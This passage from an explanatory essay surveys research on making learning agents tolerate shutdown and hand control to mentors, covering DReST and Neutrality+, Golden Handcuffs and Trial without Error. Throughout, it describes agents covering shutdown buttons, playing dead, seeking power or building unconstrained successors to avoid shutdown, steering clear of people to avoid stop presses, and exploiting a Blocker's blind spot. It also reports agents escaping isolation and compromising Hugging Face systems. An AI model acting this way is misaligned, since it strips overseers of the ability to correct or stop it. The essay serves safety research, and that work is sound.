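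An operator could divide a robot's life into working days and let the robot postpone closing time. Each evening, however, the robot would have to forget the previous day's closing time, and it would learn to be neutral about nightly pauses, which is different from being neutral about permanent shutdown. Simulation is more promising. An engineer working on Silver's agents could run the same simulated world thousands of times, erase the agent's memory between runs and count the steps. Sutton and Javed's agent could perhaps rehearse short lives in its own model of the world, if that model were good enough.

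Either agent would then go back to learning from ordinary reward, which would work against what it had learned. In the example with the two coins, let p be the probability that the agent chooses the long run, and suppose it now earns the plain values of 4 for the long run and 2 for the short one. A simple policy-gradient method changes the log-odds of the long run, on average, by the step size times p(1 − p) × (4 − 2). This change is largest at p = 0.5, where a neutral agent starts. With a step size of 0.1, p rises to 0.9 after about 66 runs, and neutrality falls from 1 to 0.47. Cullen and colleagues tested their agents after training had ended, so their results don't show how quickly this would happen in a larger system. Designers could keep mixing in DReST runs while the agent works, but an agent that can tell the simulator from the greenhouse may learn to be neutral only in the simulator.

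Dividing each reward by the maximum available for its length would remove the incentive to favor one length, since both coins would then be worth 1. But nothing would bring the agent back to an even split if chance moved it away. Q-learning normally takes the action with the highest value, so it can't choose evenly between two lengths unless their values are exactly equal. PPO and A2C can learn to randomize, but they are among the methods most likely to learn to avoid an off switch.

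Randomizing is one way to get neutral behavior under uncertainty, but a designer might try to produce that behavior directly. An agent with Neutrality+ can act as though it had a fixed chance of shutdown at every step, whatever it does. If that chance is one in ten and later rewards are not otherwise discounted, the 0.9 chance of continuing serves as the discount factor. The greenhouse robot then assigns to picking, and to covering its button, the same values that Q-learning does when it ignores interruptions, so it leaves the button alone. A continual learner could therefore approximate neutrality without repeated runs if its software treated each shutdown as missing data rather than as the end of all reward.

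This method would have the same weaknesses as the protection Q-learning provides. Over a long horizon, small errors in a neural network could still make the robot cover its shutdown button, and the software would still have to avoid using any information in the agent's own model about how to prevent a shutdown.

### Do the theorems show danger, and what does the remedy cost?

Thorstad accepts the first theorem's proof but not its use in arguments about catastrophe. The theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to do anything, and a request can change what the agent does. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. And an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between tampering with the button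 after a request and leaving it alone, so it no longer satisfies one of the theorem's assumptions. To argue from the theorem to catastrophe, one must also assume that the agent badly misunderstands what people want or hardly cares about it. Thorstad thinks this assumption is much stronger than the modest claim that agents won't always do what people want.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorem as a prediction, though Thornley presents the theorems mainly as a guide to which assumptions designers should try to break. The criticism is weaker when applied to the agents that Silver and Sutton describe. A request matters to them only through its effect on their reward, so the additional assumption is built into the design unless someone gives them a reason to care. Language models understand requests better, but even they can ignore limits. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes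 a July 2026 test in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, where 700 of them compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that the agents disregarded limits, but not that they resisted a clear request to stop.

Thorstad's other objection is that neutral agents perform badly. If the shorter run offers a coin worth 2 and the longer run a coin worth 4, an agent that always chooses the longer run earns 4, while a neutral one earns 3 on average. If the longer run offered 100, the neutral agent would average only 51, yet it would still count as perfectly useful by Cullen and colleagues' measure. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that he is better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that paying makes jail less likely.

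Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. Dominance reasoning of this kind goes wrong when someone prefers one of the outcomes, as the tax dodger prefers freedom to jail, but a neutral agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. This shows that the agent is consistent, but not that it serves its owner well. The more practical reply is that the coin example exaggerates the loss, because the agent in it knows exactly how long each choice will let it run. Under uncertainty, an agent with Neutrality+ wouldn't choose at random, and it would still invest for the future. It would also look after itself in most ways, because only the shutdown signal counts as the end of its run. In one example, a trash-collecting robot with four steps left can cross a busy road at once, with a 50% chance of being wrecked, or wait one step for the traffic to clear. Crossing at once is worth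 2 on average and waiting is worth 3, so it waits.

The remaining drawback of neutrality is recklessness. The agent that stole $2 gave up about $97 on average, and the loss would be far greater if an early shutdown ended years of profitable work. Owners of long-lived agents therefore have the most to lose from neutrality, but without it, those agents would also give up the most to keep running.

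## Handing over to a mentor where mistakes cannot be undone

An agent with no preference about how long it runs may take ruinous risks for a small gain. A learner can also do lasting damage just by trying an action. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It shouldn't rule out either action, because either could be the good one, but it can't test them safely. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake or that someone regularly resets it, but a robot that learns in a real greenhouse can't count on either.

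### Why thorough exploration is fatal

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are certain to end up acting as well as possible in any computable world, given the situation they have reached. They proved that for any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event occurs or the agent permanently loses any recognizable opportunity to cause it. They describe an agent that can't even destroy itself as incapacitated.

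Suppose the greenhouse robot has pulled a lever 20 times and will never pull it again. In some computable world, everything up to now would have looked the same, but the 21st pull would bring maximum reward forever. A robot that stops at 20 does badly in that world, so a robot with the guarantee must pull again, and by the same argument it can never stop for good. This applies to every sequence of actions that it keeps getting chances to carry out. If one of those sequences has a 1% chance of destroying the robot each time, the robot's chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.004%.

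The proof assumes that the true world doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent in such a world could stop looking for something better. A slightly weaker version covers agents that become optimal only on average over time, the kind of guarantee Orseau and Armstrong proved for their ideal planner.

Results that require an agent to visit every state infinitely often are therefore little use in a dangerous world. If one of the actions that Q-learning has to keep trying is fatal, the robot is destroyed before the guarantee about overrides applies.

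An agent can avoid this by exploring less, but it may then miss something good. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either always gives 0, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875, while ignoring it is worth 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.455. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore stops trying the action, even if it would have started giving reward at step 101.

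### Asking for help

A mentor who already knows how to behave safely can explore in the agent's place. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either asks the mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes, however, the agent can ask less and less often and still avoid them.

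The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states and no resets. It assumes that what an agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. Over T steps, the bound on the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions in which states can differ. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. A camera image has far more than ten. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids this dependence by allowing only a finite number of possible worlds, each with a finite number of states.

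An agent without a mentor can refuse to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. Plaut (2025) showed in *Learning When Not to Learn* that this fails when everything is unfamiliar, because the agent then has no safe way to find out which actions are worthwhile.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses an agent's own expectations to decide when a mentor should take over. The agent is a version of AIXI, the ideal planner that considers every computable world. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it considers a reward of −L possible, for some large number L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects little gain from trying anything new and sees a risk of a large loss.

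The agent's value V is its expected discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. Let q be the share of its future, discounted in the same way, in which it expects to receive −L. If L is 99 and all other rewards are close to 1, then

V = 1 × (1 − q) − 99 × q = 1 − 100q

A mentor takes over when V falls to −1, which happens when q reaches 2%. A 2% chance of receiving −99 forever, starting now, is enough to cause this. With γ = 0.99, so is the certainty of receiving −99 forever starting within about 389 steps. Because V is the value of the agent's best plan, a danger the agent can easily avoid doesn't cause a handover.

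The agent turns down risky ideas well before this point. Suppose the greenhouse robot earns 0.9 a step with its usual way of pruning, and a new way would earn 1 a step unless it caused a disaster, after which the robot would get −99 a step forever. The new way is better only if the chance of disaster is below 0.1%. If the usual way earned only 0.5, the robot would accept a chance of up to 0.5%. The more the agent already earns, the more cautious it is, which explains the name.

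This caution would also keep the agent from learning anything the mentors know, so mentors also take over at random. At each step t, the agent follows this procedure:

1. If a random mentor period is under way, the mentor acts.
2. Otherwise, with probability η(t), a new mentor period of H(t) steps begins. If there are several mentors, each has a fixed probability of being chosen.
3. If no period begins and V is −1 or less, a mentor acts for this one step.
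4. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

For their proof, Ebtekar and Cohen use

η(t) = t^(−1/3) and H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ))

Mentor periods become rarer but longer, since the benefits of a mentor's approach may take a long time to appear. The approximate share of steps under a random mentor period follows from these formulas:

| Step t | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
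|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 56% | 93% | 99% |
| One million | 19% | 70% | 96% |
| One billion | 3% | 26% | 78% |

A robot that acts once a second takes 12 days to reach a million steps and 32 years to reach a billion. With γ = 0.99, the mentor would still be doing a quarter of the work after those 32 years. The mentor's share eventually falls to zero, and a less demanding schedule might work in practice, but agents with longer horizons need more help from their mentors.

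### How well it performs

Let Gₜ be the amount by which the best mentor's value, starting from the agent's situation at step t, exceeds the agent's own value, or 0 if the agent does at least as well. Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem gives a bound of the form

E[G₁² + G₂² + … + G_T²] ≤ c · T^(2/3) · ln T

where c depends on L, γ, the mentors' probabilities of being chosen and w, the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world. The sum grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average squared gap goes to zero. The agent eventually matches or beats every mentor almost all the time.

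A related theorem limits the expected number of steps on which V is −1 or less, over the agent's whole life, to

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

Suppose L is 99, γ is 0.99, and the true world has a description only 100 bits long, so w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The limit is then about 690,000 steps. The capability theorem is much weaker with these numbers. No gap can exceed 1 anyway, and even with a single mentor, the theorem's bound falls below 1 only after more than 10¹⁹ steps. The agent may do far better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't establish this for any realistic lifetime.

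The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation, as does Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility. If the agent has already flooded the greenhouse, it only needs to do as well as a mentor would in a flooded greenhouse. Plaut and colleagues criticize earlier mentor-based results for this, and compare their own agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's initial state and makes every decision. Ebtekar and Cohen must rely on a separate safety theorem for protection against lasting damage.

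### What it will not be the first to do

Let E be any event that a computer program can recognize from the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. By Ebtekar and Cohen's Corollary 6, if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant, the agent's own plan never causes E until a mentor has caused it. If E is a catastrophe that no mentor would cause, the agent won't cause it either, and nobody has to tell the agent what E is.

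The proof relies on the agent treating anything new as possibly disastrous. The agent considers a world that behaves exactly like the real one until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds. The shorter the program that recognizes E, the more probability the agent gives to such worlds. If an action would cause E and the agent gives probability P to receiving −L forever afterwards, the action is worth at most 1 − (L + 1)P. The agent acts for itself only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses this action once P reaches 2/(L + 1).

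The protection weakens gradually as mentors set precedents by causing E. If L is a thousand times the required minimum, the agent's own plan still can't cause E until at least the 37th occurrence.

The required L doubles with each additional bit in the program. Even if C were zero, an L of 99 would cover only programs of up to 6 bits. A program of 1,000 bits, about as long as two lines of text, would require an L of about 10³⁰¹, and recognizing an injured worker from camera images would take a much longer program. But raising L makes the agent more timid and weakens the performance bounds, since the limit on safety handovers grows in proportion to L.

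Harmless events can also be easy to recognize. With a large enough L, the agent would hand over at step 1,048,576 just because a short program can pick out that power of two. It would also be unable to achieve anything easily recognizable that no mentor had achieved, as Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge. This is a serious drawback for companies that want agents to discover things humans don't know. Some methods, such as the one in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), combine pessimism about dangers with optimism about opportunities, but telling the two apart requires further assumptions about the environment.

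Still, these theorems drop two assumptions that most results on interruption need, so the world may keep changing and the agent may never see the same state twice. They instead require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that considers every computable world can meet this requirement, but no computer can run it. Under Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, no agent that can be built will meet it.

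The mentors must also be able to act safely in whatever situation the agent leaves them in. A gardener who has never flooded an aisle may not know what to do when the robot hands over control beside an open valve.

### Does the agent try to keep control?

Ebtekar and Cohen write that their Golden Handcuffs agent optimizes "as if it would never yield to a mentor". Its value V is the best return it could get by choosing every later action itself. If a mentor picks tomatoes half as fast as the robot, a planner that foresaw handovers would count the lost reward and might avoid places where they happen. The Golden Handcuffs agent doesn't count this loss, so it has no reason to avoid a handover for its own sake. Like Orseau and Armstrong's planner, it relies on a false assumption about its own future that its models can't correct.

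Ebtekar and Cohen point out a weakness in such assumptions. Imagine an agent designed to plan as if its shutdown button did nothing. If it learns that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap an agent that kept running after a press, it may decide to play dead when someone presses it. Playing dead would lose it reward, so it might use persuasion or seek power to avoid having to. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because it initiates its own handovers, and a mentor can then redirect it or shut it down. But they warn that the agent could build a successor without its constraints, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

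The agent's dislike of novelty can give it a reason to avoid people. The first press of a stop button is a new event that a short program can recognize. Suppose the greenhouse robot assigns a 5% chance to receiving a reward of −99 forever after a press. Its value after a press is then at most −4. If walking past a worker carries a 1% chance of a first press, the robot's value falls from 1 to 0.95, so it will give up almost 5% of its reward to take another route. The safety theorem may rule out taping over the button, because that would also be new, but keeping to a familiar aisle on the far side of the greenhouse is not new. Mentors could reduce this incentive by having people press the button during mentor periods, so that the robot sees good rewards continue after a pause.

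A permanent shutdown couldn't be rehearsed in this way. The theorems assume that the true world never stops providing observations and rewards, and Ebtekar and Cohen count any missing reward as 0. An agent that expects close to 1 for continuing therefore loses by being switched off, as in Martin and colleagues' analysis of death. The result covers temporary handovers but doesn't remove the incentive to avoid permanent shutdown.

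### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already designed a cautious agent with a mentor. The agent ranks possible worlds by the probability it assigns them and takes the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those worlds is best.

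Suppose the greenhouse robot assigns probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% to three possible worlds. A new way of pruning is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in them, while the usual way is worth 0.6 in all three. With β = 0.95, the robot considers only the first two worlds. The new way is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the robot adopts it. With β = 0.99, the robot must also consider the third world, so it keeps to the usual way.

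To decide when to ask for help, the agent randomly draws one possible world and one possible mentor policy according to its current beliefs. It asks if that mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is worth 0. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if a mentor chooses by coin toss between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to take the 1 more than half the time.

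For any event E that a program can recognize quickly enough, the probability that the agent never causes E before its mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

where c depends on E, and w is again the initial probability of the true world. If c is 0.001 and w is 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Ebtekar and Cohen's condition on L doesn't depend on w, and their agent is simpler. They also show how quickly it catches up with its mentors, whereas Cohen and Hutter proved only that their agent eventually does.

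None of these papers tests the pessimistic agents, but Cohen and colleagues tested a related agent, Mentee, in simulated 10 × 10 grids with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. Mentee hands over to a mentor when the expected information from watching is high. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee handed over on 6.7% of steps and collected more reward than its mentor, while three agents designed for thorough exploration eventually fell into traps.

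### Training a program to intervene

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) put a person between an ordinary deep learning agent and three Atari games. For 4.5 hours, the person blocked any action that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person and took over. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while unsupervised agents caused more than ten thousand in each game.

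Road Runner was harder because agents can score more by dying at the right moment, which lets them replay an easy part of the first level. After 16 million frames, one agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and it learned to die there for the extra points. The researchers corrected mistakes in the training data and retrained the Blocker. This cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without supervision. An agent that keeps learning for years would have much more time to find such failures.

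Saunders and colleagues also found that the agent still needed the Blocker after mastering Pong, because it attempted a catastrophic action in about 1.2% of games. The rate fell to 0.3% when they stopped it from learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from its choices. The agent had been forgetting to avoid those actions because it no longer experienced the penalty. An agent that has to keep learning can't solve this problem by switching learning off.

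A person needs more time to collect examples of dangerous actions when the agent attempts them less often. In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw one catastrophic attempt in every 166, so collecting 120 examples took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a game with many rooms to explore would take at least a year.

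People still do most of the supervision when robots learn in the real world. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes current systems in which an operator watches the robot, decides when to step in and supplies the correct action. It gives these tasks to a second learning agent and keeps the human as a backup. Ebtekar and Cohen's mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the overseer in Saunders and colleagues' method must recognize every catastrophic one. Knowing a safe action is easier because people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions that they wouldn't recognize as dangerous.

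### What a neural network would have to preserve

Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that existing machine learning methods might approximate their agent, since some recent work explains the success of neural networks by their preference for simple hypotheses. They haven't built such an approximation, and ordinary training would remove several of the properties their proofs depend on.

The network would have to keep predicting that something terrible might happen in unfamiliar situations, although it never receives a negative reward. A network trained on rewards between 0 and 1 will normally predict values between 0 and 1 everywhere. The designers would therefore need a separate way to estimate the chance of −L. This estimate would have to fall as a situation became familiar, but not in situations that merely looked similar. It would also have to be accurate, because with L = 99, an error of one percentage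 point in q changes V by 1, which is half the gap between the value for an agent that predicts no risk and the value at which it hands over.

The value that triggers a handover must keep estimating what would happen if the agent followed its own plan without the mentor. Suppose the greenhouse robot approaches a flooded aisle and assigns a 5% chance to a reward of −99 forever, so that V is −4. A mentor takes over and leads it around the water, and the reward continues at 0.9. A critic that learns from what actually happens, as in Sarsa or PPO, will come to predict about 0.9 for that spot, because its data include the mentor's rescues. On a later visit V stays high, no handover occurs, and the robot drives into the water.

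Finally, the network must not forget which actions are dangerous. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent, the probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten after the agent had mastered the game. A continual learner whose estimate of danger varied that much would sometimes call its mentor needlessly and sometimes fail to call when it should. The planner would make this worse, because it searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, and the network would overvalue plans whose danger it had forgotten.
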